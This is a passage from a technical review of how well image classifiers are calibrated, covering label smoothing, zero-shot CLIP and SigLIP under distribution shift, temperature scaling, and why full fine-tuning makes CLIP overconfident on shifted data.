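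Label smoothing is the regulariser with the clearest link to underconfidence. It spreads a small share $\lambda$ of the target probability equally over all $K$ classes, so the target for the true class is $1 - \lambda + \lambda/K$ rather than 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, this is about 0.90. A network that matched these targets perfectly would have a confidence of about 0.90 even on images it always classified correctly.

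Minderer and colleagues tested the effect of label smoothing directly by training the same EfficientNet on ImageNet with different amounts of it. Before temperature scaling, the networks trained with some smoothing had the lowest ECE on corrupted images, and the best amount depended on how severe the corruption was. After temperature scaling on clean data, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity, so smoothing had only shifted average confidence. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the underconfident family in their larger comparison, was also the only family trained with label smoothing.

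Networks without pretraining show the same behaviour. Among the models that Roschewitz and colleagues trained from random weights, those trained with both label smoothing and a penalty on confident predictions had the lowest uncorrected ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On two tasks, their ECE was half that of models trained in the standard way. These models were often worse calibrated in-distribution, as Hekler and colleagues also found for the newer ImageNet networks. Regularisation can therefore produce both effects without pretraining, but there is no comparable evidence that pretraining can produce them without regularisation.

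A proper test would compare versions of one architecture trained with and without pretraining, and with and without each regulariser. Hekler and colleagues point out that this would take large-scale training runs. A first step that needs less compute is to compare the public versions of ConvNeXt-B with and without ImageNet-22k pretraining, which have accuracies of 86.3% and 84.4% on ImageNet. If both are underconfident by a similar amount, pretraining is unlikely to be the main cause.

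### Biomedical images

Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT from their ImageNet weights on four medical tasks. The datasets ranged from 780 breast ultrasound images to more than 109,000 retinal scans, with chest X-rays and skin lesion photographs in between. They first trained a new classification layer with the rest of the network frozen, then trained the whole network with smaller learning rates for the early layers.

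Unlike on ImageNet, there was no trade-off between accuracy and calibration, and the newer networks did not form a distinct group. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four tasks. When the team corrupted the skin images in 15 ways, ECE rose with classification error for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. BEiT's ECE rose the least, but ConvNeXt had the lowest ECE overall.

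ConvNeXt and BEiT had started from ImageNet weights, so those weights alone were evidently not enough to preserve the pattern on a new task. Hekler and colleagues suggest that the robustness on ImageNet came from how the networks were trained, particularly from extensive pretraining on similar images. The satellite results are evidence against the idea that pretraining on similar images is enough, because encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images became more overconfident on such images than general-purpose encoders did. The comparison is loose, since those encoders stayed frozen while the medical ones did not. Training on ImageNet's own labels may also have made the networks underconfident, and fine-tuning on medical labels with a different recipe may have removed that effect.

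The medical experiments included no networks trained from scratch, so they don't conflict with Roschewitz and colleagues' finding that pretraining helps on medical tasks. They show that a network's calibration on ImageNet poorly predicts its calibration after fine-tuning on another kind of image.

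## How well calibrated zero-shot CLIP models are

Unlike almost all the networks in the previous section, a zero-shot classifier isn't trained on the task's labels. OpenAI's CLIP and its open copies have a reputation for good calibration, even on shifted data, but only some of them deserve it. Much of the difference in their calibration comes from one number in the formula for their confidence.

### How CLIP produces a probability

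CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. The user puts each class name into a sentence, such as "a photo of a beagle", and the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector. The image encoder turns the image into a vector of the same size. CLIP then computes the cosine similarity between the image and each sentence, a number between −1 and 1 that is higher when the two vectors point in more similar directions. If $c_k$ is the similarity with class $k$, the probability of that class is

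$$p_k = \frac{\exp(s\,c_k)}{\sum_j \exp(s\,c_j)}.$$

The multiplier $s$ is the logit scale. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (Levine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) gives it as 100, the value in OpenAI's public code.

Suppose an image has similarities of 0.28 with "beagle", 0.25 with "basset hound" and 0.22 with "foxhound".

| Logit scale | Beagle | Basset hound | Foxhound |
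|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The model predicts "beagle" at every scale, but its confidence ranges from near certainty to slightly above chance. Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ is the same as changing the scale from 100 to $100/T$, so temperature scaling a zero-shot model amounts to choosing a better logit scale.

CLIP learns the scale in its softmax during pretraining, when its task is to match each image in a batch to its own caption. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the right match, computed with the same softmax, so training moves the scale towards a value that gives good probabilities for matching captions. Most of the wrong captions in a batch describe something unrelated to the image, whereas the wrong classes for an ImageNet photo of a dog include dozens of other breeds.

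The number of classes also affects confidence. If the right class has a similarity of 0.28 and every other class has 0.22, the confidence at scale 100 is 0.98 with 10 classes and 0.29 with 1,000. Pretraining does not ensure that either figure matches the accuracy.

### What shift means for a zero-shot model

A zero-shot model is not trained on the task's data, so it has no in-distribution data in the usual sense. For CLIP, ImageNet photographs and sketches are both new test sets. Researchers could measure shift from the pretraining images instead, but OpenAI has not released CLIP's pretraining images, so outsiders can't tell which test sets are unlike them.

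Fitting a temperature gives distribution shift a clear meaning again. If experimenters fit the temperature on ImageNet photographs, then sketches are shifted relative to those photographs, and they can check whether the same temperature suits both.

Zero-shot models are also subject to a kind of shift that other classifiers aren't, because the wording of the classes can change. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) reports that CLIP's accuracy on the same CIFAR-10 images is 88.97% with English class names, 85.97% with French names, 33.73% with Chinese names, and 9.11% with Swahili names, which is no better than guessing among the ten classes.

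### The argument for good calibration

The argument that zero-shot CLIP models should be well calibrated is based on three premises: they are never trained on the task's labels, their pretraining data are broad, and their accuracy is stable across datasets.

The premise about labels draws on a mechanism that Guo and colleagues proposed, in which a network grows overconfident on training examples it already gets right. A zero-shot model isn't trained on ImageNet's labels, so it can't become overconfident on them this way. But its pretraining loss is also a negative log-likelihood, so it can become overconfident when matching images to captions, and that overconfidence could carry over to class names.

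Fitting a model to labels doesn't always harm its calibration. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, evaluated 523 classifiers on ordinary ImageNet images. The best-calibrated CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 with a linear probe trained on ImageNet's labels, had an ECE of 0.013 and was better calibrated than 96% of the other models. The paper includes the 96% figure in a headline finding that zero-shot CLIP is well calibrated, but this model isn't zero-shot, so the figure is not evidence for that finding.

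Galil and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP models tended to be better calibrated than other networks of their size, except for some vision transformers, and that adding a linear probe worsened the calibration of some CLIP models. The lowest ECE they report, 0.0054, is for a very small vision transformer trained on labels instead of captions. They did not measure calibration on shifted data.

The premise about broad data holds for everyday photographs but much less for specialist images. In the comparison that included the Swahili class names, CLIP correctly classifies only 24.74% of DermaMNIST, a set of small skin-lesion images. Low accuracy doesn't prove bad calibration, because confidence might be low too, but we can't assume a model is well calibrated on images when it has so little relevant training data.

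CLIP's accuracy varies widely across datasets. For CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder, *Efficient and Context-Aware Label Propagation for Zero-/Few-Shot Training-Free Adaptation of Vision-Language Model* (2024) reports 93.35% on Caltech, a set of common objects, 42.01% on the satellite images of EuroSAT and 23.67% on aircraft models. Accuracy is more stable across shifted versions of ImageNet, where newer models have improved on CLIP. At the same model size, *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports that accuracy falls from ImageNet to ObjectNet by 13.0 percentage points for CLIP, 5.5 for SigLIP (a later image-text model from Google) and 4.6 for its successor, SigLIP 2.

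A model can stay well calibrated when its accuracy drops if its confidence drops too, as CLIP's sometimes does. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) reports an accuracy of 15.75% and an ECE of 0.063 on aircraft for CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder. Mean confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so it was at most 0.22. On EuroSAT the same model was more accurate, at 23.67%, but its ECE was 0.148. So the premises make good calibration plausible for common objects, but the size of the error has to be measured.

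### OpenAI's models and the open copies

The favourable view of CLIP goes back to 2021, when Minderer and colleagues found it "well-calibrated given its accuracy" on ImageNet. They plotted ECE against classification error, and CLIP did well compared with models of similar accuracy, which is a weaker result than having the lowest ECE overall. They also tested CLIP on ImageNet-V2, -R and -A, and found that model families compared in largely the same way as on ImageNet. All the CLIP models in the study were OpenAI's, trained on WIT, a private dataset of 400 million image-text pairs.

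Levine and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion two years later. They tested nine models from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains CLIP-style models on public data. The test sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SUN397, a set of scene images in 397 categories, with several prompt wordings for each. The table gives the mean ECE for six of the nine models. The middle column of results uses one temperature per model, fitted on ImageNet, and the last uses temperatures fitted on labelled data from the test task.

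| Image encoder | Pretraining pairs | As released | Temperature from ImageNet | Temperature from the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 400 million | 0.063 | 0.022 | 0.009 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2 billion | 0.047 | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| ViT-L/14 | 400 million | 0.067 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| ViT-L/14 | 2 billion | 0.032 | 0.024 | 0.009 |
| ResNet-50 | 15 million | 0.267 | 0.076 | 0.026 |
| ResNet-50 | 12 million | 0.266 | 0.062 | 0.033 |

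The two verdicts differ more in wording than in substance, because Levine and colleagues judged the models against perfect calibration while Minderer and colleagues compared them with other networks. An ECE of 0.03 to 0.07 is miscalibration, but it is about what Guo and colleagues measured for an ImageNet ResNet in 2017. The two ResNet-50s are much worse. They had a tiny fraction of the pretraining data, but their architecture also differs, so the table can't separate the two causes. Among the transformers, increasing the pretraining data from 400 million image-text pairs to 2 billion lowered the ECE of the models as released in all three available comparisons. After temperature scaling on ImageNet, that advantage disappeared in two of the three.

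None of these test sets is a shifted version of ImageNet. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on such shifts. It compares 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 networks trained on ImageNet, using ordinary ImageNet images, the five ImageNet shifts and a set of video frames. As released, the CLIP models were not consistently better calibrated than the ImageNet networks. Models trained on LAION-80M, a subset of 80 million pairs from the public LAION collection, were clearly worse. Models trained on WIT formed a separate, better-calibrated group, and Tu and colleagues concluded that earlier praise for CLIP's calibration was based mainly on these models.

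The team's figures for individual models make the contrast easier to see.

| Image encoder | Pretraining data | Accuracy | ECE as released | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | WIT | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| ViT-L/14 | WIT | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 400 million | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
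| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The WIT rows come from a different comparison in the same study, probably on the same test images. If so, as released, OpenAI's models had about half the ECE of the LAION models or less, but they had no advantage after temperature scaling. OpenAI's models seem to be well calibrated because their logit scale happens to suit these test sets. The LAION models rank and separate the classes well enough to be just as well calibrated once their logits are rescaled.

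*Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.050 for OpenAI's ViT-B/16, averaged over four of the five ImageNet shifts and without temperature scaling. This agrees with the earlier WIT figures.

The LAION models also did worse here than in the tests by Levine and colleagues. The ViT-L/14 trained on 400 million pairs had an ECE of 0.067 on CIFAR and scenes and 0.17 on ImageNet and its shifts. Differences in bins and prompts may explain some of the 0.10 gap, but it is too large to dismiss. How well calibrated a zero-shot model appears therefore depends on the test datasets, even when none of them resembles a training set.

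Cleaner pretraining data didn't reliably improve calibration. When developers used a trained CLIP model to remove images with poorly matching captions from CommonPool, another large web collection, the resulting ViT-B/16 was more accurate (0.53 against 0.43), but its ECE before temperature scaling rose from 0.06 to 0.11. The ViT-L/14's ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.08. MetaCLIP, which was trained on web data balanced by topic, had a lower ECE than LAION gave (0.09 against 0.13). After temperature scaling, the differences were small and had no clear direction.

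The choice of prompt made little difference to calibration. With OpenAI's ViT-B/16, a single sentence per class and the standard set of 80 sentences both gave an ECE of 0.05. Sentences written by language models gave between 0.05 and 0.07, and after temperature scaling every set gave 0.06.

### One temperature for many tasks

Fitting a temperature takes labelled images, which a zero-shot model is meant to do without. Levine and colleagues therefore fitted it only once per model, on ImageNet with the prompt "a photo of" followed by the class name, and reused it for every other task. The best temperature for each model was nearly the same across datasets and prompts. It was about 1.55 for one of the models they plotted and 1.35 for another. Both values are above 1, so these models were overconfident. In the beagle example, a temperature of 1.55 would lower the confidence from 0.95 to 0.86,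 and 1.35 would lower it to 0.89.

This transfer is surprising because the number of classes strongly affects the softmax, and the datasets ranged from 10 classes to 1,000. It is also incomplete. The seven transformers in the study had an average ECE of 0.047 as released, 0.024 with the temperature from ImageNet, which required no labels from the task, and 0.010 with a temperature fitted using the task's own labels.

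Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models*, tested how far the transfer goes with 35 image-text models. They varied one thing at a time:

- Different classes. A temperature from CIFAR-10, or from the photographs in DomainNet, substantially lowered ECE on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.
- Broader or narrower classes. A temperature fitted with labels like "bag" also worked for labels like "backpack", and the reverse, at a small cost compared with matching labels.
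- Fewer images. ECE stopped improving after 40 to 50 labelled images, even on tasks with 345 or 1,000 classes, most of which had no example among them.
- Different prompts. A temperature fitted with one simple sentence per class worked for other sentences too.

The small number of images makes sense because the method estimates a single parameter. The same patterns appeared with a more flexible, spline-based correction, so they don't depend on temperature scaling in particular.

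They then tried fitting the temperature on generated images instead of real labelled ones. A language model wrote descriptions of each class, and an image generator made one picture per class. On ImageNet-Sketch, the average ECE over four sets of classes fell from 0.17 to 0.07. The benefit varied between sets, and the ECE was still 0.12 for one that covers 17 groups of living things.

The distance between image collections only weakly predicted whether a temperature would transfer. The measure used was the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of the features that a standard network extracts from two sets of images. Combining this distance with the similarity of the class lists predicted the remaining error better than distance alone.

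Temperature scaling also changes how image-text models compare with ordinary ImageNet networks. In the 35-model study, which fitted temperatures on half of the ImageNet validation set, scaling lowered the average ECE of the image-text models to 0.05 and raised that of the ImageNet networks to 0.15. In the 84-model study, zero-shot CLIP was better calibrated than every other group after scaling, both on ImageNet and on the shifted sets. On ImageNet-A, scaling lowered the ECE of the CLIP models but not of the others.

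Part of this lead arises because scaling raises the ImageNet networks' average calibration error, which suggests that many of them started out underconfident. Hekler and colleagues found such underconfidence in newer networks, where it offsets the effect of shift until scaling on clean images corrects it. ImageNet-A also adds to the lead because it was built to be hard for ImageNet-trained networks.

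But there is also good reason to expect CLIP to have a real advantage. An ImageNet network performs best on the ImageNet validation images because they come from the same source as its training data. Those images are as unfamiliar to CLIP as any other test set of everyday objects, so a temperature fitted on them is a better guide to CLIP's confidence on other test sets than to the ImageNet network's.

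Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, argue that a temperature chosen using labelled source data often fails to transfer under shift. They instead choose it without labels, by bringing the image-text model's predictions on the new images as close as possible to those of a network trained on the task. They judge the result by how well it helps to estimate that network's accuracy, so their experiments don't directly test the claim about transfer. However, their datasets include handwritten digits and satellite images, which are further from ImageNet than most of what the two studies by Tu's group covered, so a temperature that works for sketches of household objects could still fail on them.

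### SigLIP and other newer models

Li and colleagues also report that CLIP's raw similarities give nearly uniform probabilities, with the top class barely above the rest even when the prediction is right. They describe SigLIP's raw scores as badly calibrated too. They applied the softmax to the cosine similarities without the logit scale, as in the bottom row of the beagle table, so their result does not contradict the overconfidence that Levine and colleagues found, which concerns a different quantity.

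With 1,000 classes, the highest confidence that any such model could reach is

$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1} + 999\,e^{-1}} \approx 0.007,$$

and that would take a perfect match with one class and the exact opposite with all the others. Li and colleagues trace the underconfidence to a trade-off in contrastive training. The missing scale explains it without any such theory, and a user who keeps the scale won't see it.

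SigLIP differs from CLIP in a way that could affect calibration. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains that CLIP's loss compares the captions in a batch with each other, while SigLIP's loss scores each image-text pair separately with a sigmoid function. A picture of a dog on a sofa can therefore match "dog" and "sofa" with a probability of 0.9 each. To use SigLIP as a classifier, a user passes its scores through a softmax, which forces the class probabilities to sum to 1, a constraint that was not part of SigLIP's training.

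As expected, *Language as a Label* (2025), a small study of human posture classification, found that SigLIP's scores were flatter than those of two CLIP-style models and that a single temperature improved its calibration less. But the comparison favoured the CLIP-style models when all the models shared one temperature, and there is no reason to use the same temperature for models that learned different scales.

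After fitting a separate temperature for each model, the larger study by Tu and colleagues found no such weakness in SigLIP. Scaling lowered SigLIP's ECE from 0.08 to 0.05 for the ViT-B/16 and from 0.07 to 0.04 for the ViT-L/16. The corresponding CLIP models both started at 0.06, and scaling left the ViT-B/16 at 0.06 and lowered the ViT-L/16 to 0.05. SigLIP was slightly worse calibrated than CLIP as released and slightly better after scaling, and it was also more accurate. The study's summary table lists SigLIP as weak on calibration, but its discussion describes the model's calibration error as low, which the figures after scaling support. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 are too small to rank the two models, but they give no sign that the sigmoid loss ruins calibration.

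The most accurate model in the same comparison, from the newer image-text family ViTamin, was poorly calibrated. Its accuracy was 0.79, and its ECE was 0.21 as released and still 0.17 after temperature scaling. A smaller ViTamin model had an accuracy of 0.62 and an ECE of 0.37 as released. Both models' ECE as released was close to their error rate, as happens when a classifier's confidence is close to 1 on every image. The models may really be that overconfident, or their logits may have had the wrong scale during the evaluation. But temperature scaling should have corrected a wrong scale, so the remaining ECE of 0.17 is unexplained.

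### The claim that survives

Not all zero-shot CLIP models are well calibrated on shifted data. The LAION models had ECEs of 0.11 to 0.17 on ImageNet and its shifted versions, so a user who relies on their confidence will trust too many wrong answers. OpenAI's original transformers were roughly calibrated, with ECEs of about 0.05 or 0.06, but apparently because their scale suits the usual benchmarks.

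The strongest claim the evidence supports is that most CLIP and SigLIP models have an ECE of about 0.05 on the ImageNet shifts after their confidence is rescaled with a single temperature. A few dozen labelled photographs of ordinary objects are enough to fit that temperature. ImageNet-trained networks have a higher ECE after the same correction. For satellite images, skin lesions, or class names in languages the model handles poorly, users still need labelled examples from the task to check whether the model's confidence is reliable.

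## What full fine-tuning does to calibration

OpenAI's zero-shot models are roughly calibrated on the ImageNet shifts, but they aren't accurate enough for many tasks. Full fine-tuning on labelled images makes them more accurate but also overconfident. The overconfidence is modest on data similar to the training images and severe on shifted data, even where the fine-tuned model is at least as accurate as the zero-shot one.

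### CLIP before and after training on ImageNet

Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder on ImageNet. They added a classification head whose starting weights were CLIP's text vectors for the class names, so training began close to the zero-shot classifier. They trained the encoder and head together for 10 epochs (passes through the training images), using cross-entropy loss, the negative log-likelihood of the true class. The figures below include no temperature scaling or other correction.

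| Test set | Zero-shot accuracy | Fine-tuned accuracy | Zero-shot ECE | Fine-tuned ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.33% | 81.53% | 0.057 | 0.088 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.93% | 71.66% | 0.055 | 0.147 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.71% | 70.14% | 0.054 | 0.116 |
| ImageNet-A | 49.95% | 44.01% | 0.097 | 0.300 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.26% | 49.11% | 0.085 | 0.254 |
| ObjectNet | 54.17% | 52.56% | 0.078 | 0.275 |

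Average ECE on the five shifted sets rose from 0.0736 to 0.2186, while average accuracy fell only from 58.39% to 57.50%. Accuracy fell on three of the five sets, and if confidence had stayed the same, those losses would have added about 0.03 to the average ECE. The average ECE rose by 0.145, so most of the added error must come from changes in confidence.

This is clearest on ImageNet-Sketch, because both models were right about half the time. The zero-shot model's ECE was 0.085, so its mean confidence on sketches was at most 0.57. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but if the fine-tuned model was overconfident at every level of confidence, its mean confidence was about 0.75. On ImageNet-V2, fine-tuning raised accuracy by almost 10 percentage points but nearly tripled the ECE. Under the same assumption, mean confidence rose by at least 19 percentage points, about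 twice as much as accuracy.

ImageNet-R, which consists of artistic renditions, is the exception. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points and ECE rose by 0.06. Mean confidence was about 0.82 for the fine-tuned model and somewhere between 0.72 and 0.83 for the zero-shot model. Confidence may therefore not have risen at all, and the lost accuracy could explain the whole increase in ECE.

The ECE estimator's bias can't explain increases this large, because both models were tested on the same images and had similar accuracy on most of the shifted sets.

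On ordinary ImageNet, fine-tuning raised ECE from 0.0570 to 0.0884, a small increase next to the 13-point gain in accuracy. Under shift, the zero-shot model's average ECE was close to its ImageNet value, while the fine-tuned model's was two and a half times as high as on ImageNet. A practitioner who checked only the ImageNet validation images would therefore miss most of the increase in calibration error.

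Oh, Kim and colleagues had already reached the same conclusion about standard fine-tuning in an early version of the project, which they presented under the same title at a workshop in December 2023. That version used the same kind of CLIP model, so it isn't independent evidence.

### Other recipes and other encoders

Researchers have designed several fine-tuning recipes to preserve accuracy under shift. Oh and colleagues tested three of them:

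- LP-FT, short for linear probing then fine-tuning, starts with a random classification head. It trains the head while the encoder stays frozen, and only then trains both.
- FLYP, short for "finetune like you pretrain", has no separate head. It turns each label into a sentence and trains both of CLIP's encoders with the contrastive loss from pretraining.
- Lipsum-FT trains with cross-entropy plus a penalty that discourages changes to the pretrained match between images and text.

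| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet ECE | Average accuracy under shift | Average ECE under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.33% | 0.0570 | 58.39% | 0.0736 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 81.53% | 0.0884 | 57.50% | 0.2186 |
| FLYP | 82.69% | 0.0635 | 59.40% | 0.1836 |
| LP-FT | 82.47% | 0.0505 | 59.92% | 0.1468 |
| Lipsum-FT | 83.30% | 0.0384 | 61.04% | 0.0914 |

All three methods beat plain fine-tuning on every measure. Under shift, they were more accurate than the zero-shot model but less well calibrated. LP-FT and Lipsum-FT had lower ECEs than the zero-shot model on ordinary ImageNet, the source of the fine-tuning data, but this advantage did not carry over to the shifted data, where LP-FT's ECE was twice the zero-shot model's.

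The methods also differ in their training settings. LP-FT trained the encoder for 5 epochs, while plain fine-tuning trained it for 10, and FLYP's learning rate was a third of the rate for plain fine-tuning. Some of the improvement may therefore come from gentler training of the encoder. LP-FT scores 72.84% on ImageNet-R and 49.31% on ImageNet-A in the main results, but 70.47% and 46.29% in a second comparison, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Small differences between LP-FT and the other methods are therefore weak evidence of which is better.

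Oh and colleagues repeated most of the comparison with two other CLIP encoders. For the ResNet-50, plain fine-tuning left average accuracy under shift almost unchanged (42.52% before, 41.97% after) but raised average ECE from 0.0955 to 0.2804. On ImageNet-A, the fine-tuned ResNet-50 had 18% accuracy and an ECE of 0.47. LP-FT on this encoder had nearly the same accuracy as plain fine-tuning, but its ECE was higher on each of the five sets and averaged 0.3274.

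The paper reports inconsistent results for the larger ViT-L/14. Its summary gives plain fine-tuning an accuracy of 65.98% and an ECE of 0.2036 under shift, and LP-FT 64.11% and 0.2521, but its detailed results swap the two pairs of figures. It is therefore unclear which recipe was better, though both had far higher ECEs than the zero-shot model's 0.0711. The zero-shot model's accuracy was 70.93%, so lost accuracy matters more for this encoder and may explain 0.05 to 0.07 of the increase in ECE. With FLYP, accuracy rose slightly to 71.44%, but ECE still doubled to 0.1470.

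LP-FT helped one encoder, harmed another and had an unclear effect on a third. ECE rose above the zero-shot level with every encoder and each of these recipes.

### How the training loss raises confidence

Guo and colleagues argued in 2017 that a network can lower its loss by becoming more confident once it classifies its training examples correctly. A two-class example shows how far this goes. Suppose a classifier gives every training example the same difference $m$ between the logit of its prediction and the other logit, and gets a share $a$ of them right. Its average cross-entropy is

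$$L(m) = a \ln(1 + e^{-m}) + (1-a)\ln(1 + e^{m}).$$

The confidence is $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, and the derivative of the loss works out to

$$\frac{dL}{dm} = p - a.$$

Training therefore widens the difference as long as confidence is below training accuracy, and stops when the two are equal. The best difference is 1.39 at a training accuracy of 0.80, 2.94 at 0.95, and 4.60 at 0.99. If the classifier gets every training example right, no finite difference is best, because a larger one always fits the training data better.

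In this example, cross-entropy calibrates the classifier on its training images. Overconfidence on new images then equals training accuracy minus test accuracy. Repeated passes over the same images usually increase that difference, because the network improves more on images it has seen than on new ones from the same source.

Distribution shift makes the miscalibration worse. Unfamiliar inputs usually lower confidence by shrinking logit differences, but a classifier that starts with larger differences still has larger ones after the reduction. Suppose fine-tuning raises the two-class classifier's confidence from a calibrated 0.80 to 0.95, matching its training accuracy, and that shift reduces every logit difference by a third both before and after fine-tuning.

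| Classifier | Test data | Accuracy | Logit difference | Confidence | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | Same source | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Before fine-tuning | Shifted | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.72 | +0.12 |
| After fine-tuning | Same source | 0.85 | 2.94 | 0.95 | +0.10 |
| After fine-tuning | Shifted | 0.60 | 1.96 | 0.88 | +0.28 |

Fine-tuning more than doubles the confidence gap on the shifted data without changing accuracy there. This matches the broad pattern in the CLIP results, where ECE rose a little on ImageNet and much more on the shifted sets.

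### The size and the spread of the logits

The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so it is imprecise to summarise this mechanism, as people often do, by saying that fine-tuning makes the logits larger. The beagle in the previous section had logits of 28, 25 and 22 at CLIP's usual scale, and a confidence of 0.95. Adding 10 to all three leaves the confidence at 0.95, while the smaller logits 10, 5 and 0 give a confidence of 0.99.

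*Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* (Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2024) compared the norm and range of the logits in CLIP models adapted with learned prompts or small added layers. Earlier work had attributed overconfidence to the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared logits. In the adapted models, the norm fell substantially as calibration got worse, so a larger norm can't be the cause. The range, the highest logit minus the lowest, grew over the same comparison.

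The range is a better indicator, but it isn't a complete explanation either. Murugesan and colleagues prove that multiplying all logits by a number above 1 raises both the range and the confidence. But confidence depends on the top class's lead over its close competitors, so a larger range doesn't always raise it. Logits of 10, 9.9 and 0 have the same range as 10, 5 and 0, but they give a confidence of 0.52 rather than 0.99.

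*Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2024) considers two logits drawn independently from the same normal distribution and shows that the expected confidence rises with the variance of that distribution. Higher confidence makes a classifier miscalibrated only if its accuracy does not rise to match.

### What experiments have measured

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the best record of how logits and calibration change together during training, in *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP*. They tuned CLIP on photographs of car models with MaPLe, a method that learns prompts for both of CLIP's encoders. They trained on some of the classes and tested on images from those classes and from others. After every epoch, they measured accuracy, ECE and the average absolute difference between the original and tuned models' logits.

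At first, accuracy rose quickly and ECE fell, while the logits stayed close to the original ones. Accuracy on the training classes then levelled off, but the logits kept changing and ECE began to rise. In the last epochs, accuracy on the training classes hardly changed and accuracy on the other classes declined, while ECE and the distance from the original logits both increased markedly.

The loss would produce this order of events, and the early fall in ECE suggests that brief fine-tuning can improve calibration. However, the result covers one method on one dataset, and MaPLe leaves the encoders' original weights frozen. Lv and colleagues call the evidence illustrative rather than causal. Their distance measure also has a weakness, since adding the same number to every logit would increase it without changing any probability. They also found underconfidence at some stages of training, but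 it was less severe than the overconfidence.

Experiments that change the loss give stronger evidence about the cause. Oh and colleagues added label smoothing to a variant of FLYP with an extra constraint on the image encoder. Accuracy changed by at most 0.1 percentage points on both ImageNet and the shifted sets. Average ECE under shift fell from 0.180 to 0.126, and ECE on ImageNet from 0.065 to 0.048. Since smoothing discourages high confidence and accuracy barely changed, the lower ECE also confirms that the model had been mainly overconfident.

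Roschewitz and colleagues obtained a similar result on a wider range of tasks. They fine-tuned pretrained encoders with five losses. Without recalibration, combining label smoothing with a penalty on confident predictions gave the best calibration under shift on six of the eight tasks, but in-distribution calibration was worse on three of those six.

The causal explanation for full fine-tuning is still incomplete, because Oh and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration but not the logits or the accuracy on the training images. We can plausibly infer from the mathematics, and from experiments with prompts and adapters, that the logits spread out during those 10 epochs and that the wider spread then carried over to sketches and unusual household objects. If the fine-tuned ViT-B/16 was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence on ordinary ImageNet was about 0.90, which the two-class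 formula would produce at a training accuracy of 0.90.

### Feature distortion

The loss could also harm calibration by changing the features the encoder extracts. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues used such changes to explain why fine-tuning can lose accuracy under shift, and proposed LP-FT as the remedy.

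The argument is easiest to follow for a linear model that computes $v^\top B x$, where the matrix $B$ plays the encoder and the vector $v$ plays the head. With a squared loss, the gradient for the encoder is

$$\sum_i (v^\top B x_i - y_i)\, v\, x_i^\top.$$

Every term ends in a training input $x_i$, so an input perpendicular to all the training inputs keeps its old features, just as the perpendicular part of the starting weights stayed the same in the logistic regression described earlier. But fine-tuning also adapts the head to the new features of the training inputs. On unfamiliar inputs, the new head is applied to the old features.

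How much damage full fine-tuning does depends on how the head is initialized. A random head makes large errors, which appear in the brackets of the formula, so the encoder changes a lot before the head becomes useful. LP-FT trains the head first, so the errors are smaller when the encoder starts training and the encoder changes less.

Distortion would lower accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, and calibration would also suffer if confidence did not fall with accuracy. This could explain the ImageNet-R result, but it fits the average results less well, because accuracy under shift hardly changed while ECE tripled. However, a fine-tuned model may lose accuracy through distortion and regain it by learning the ImageNet classes better, so the two effects could partly offset each other.

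The fine-tuning by Oh and colleagues is also a poor test of the account. Their plain fine-tuning initialized the head with CLIP's text vectors, so it lacked the random head that makes distortion severe. LP-FT was the recipe that started with a random head. Its ECE was lower than plain fine-tuning's on the ViT-B/16, which could come from training the encoder for fewer epochs. Its ECE was higher on the ResNet-50, which is hard to explain if distortion is the main cause of miscalibration.

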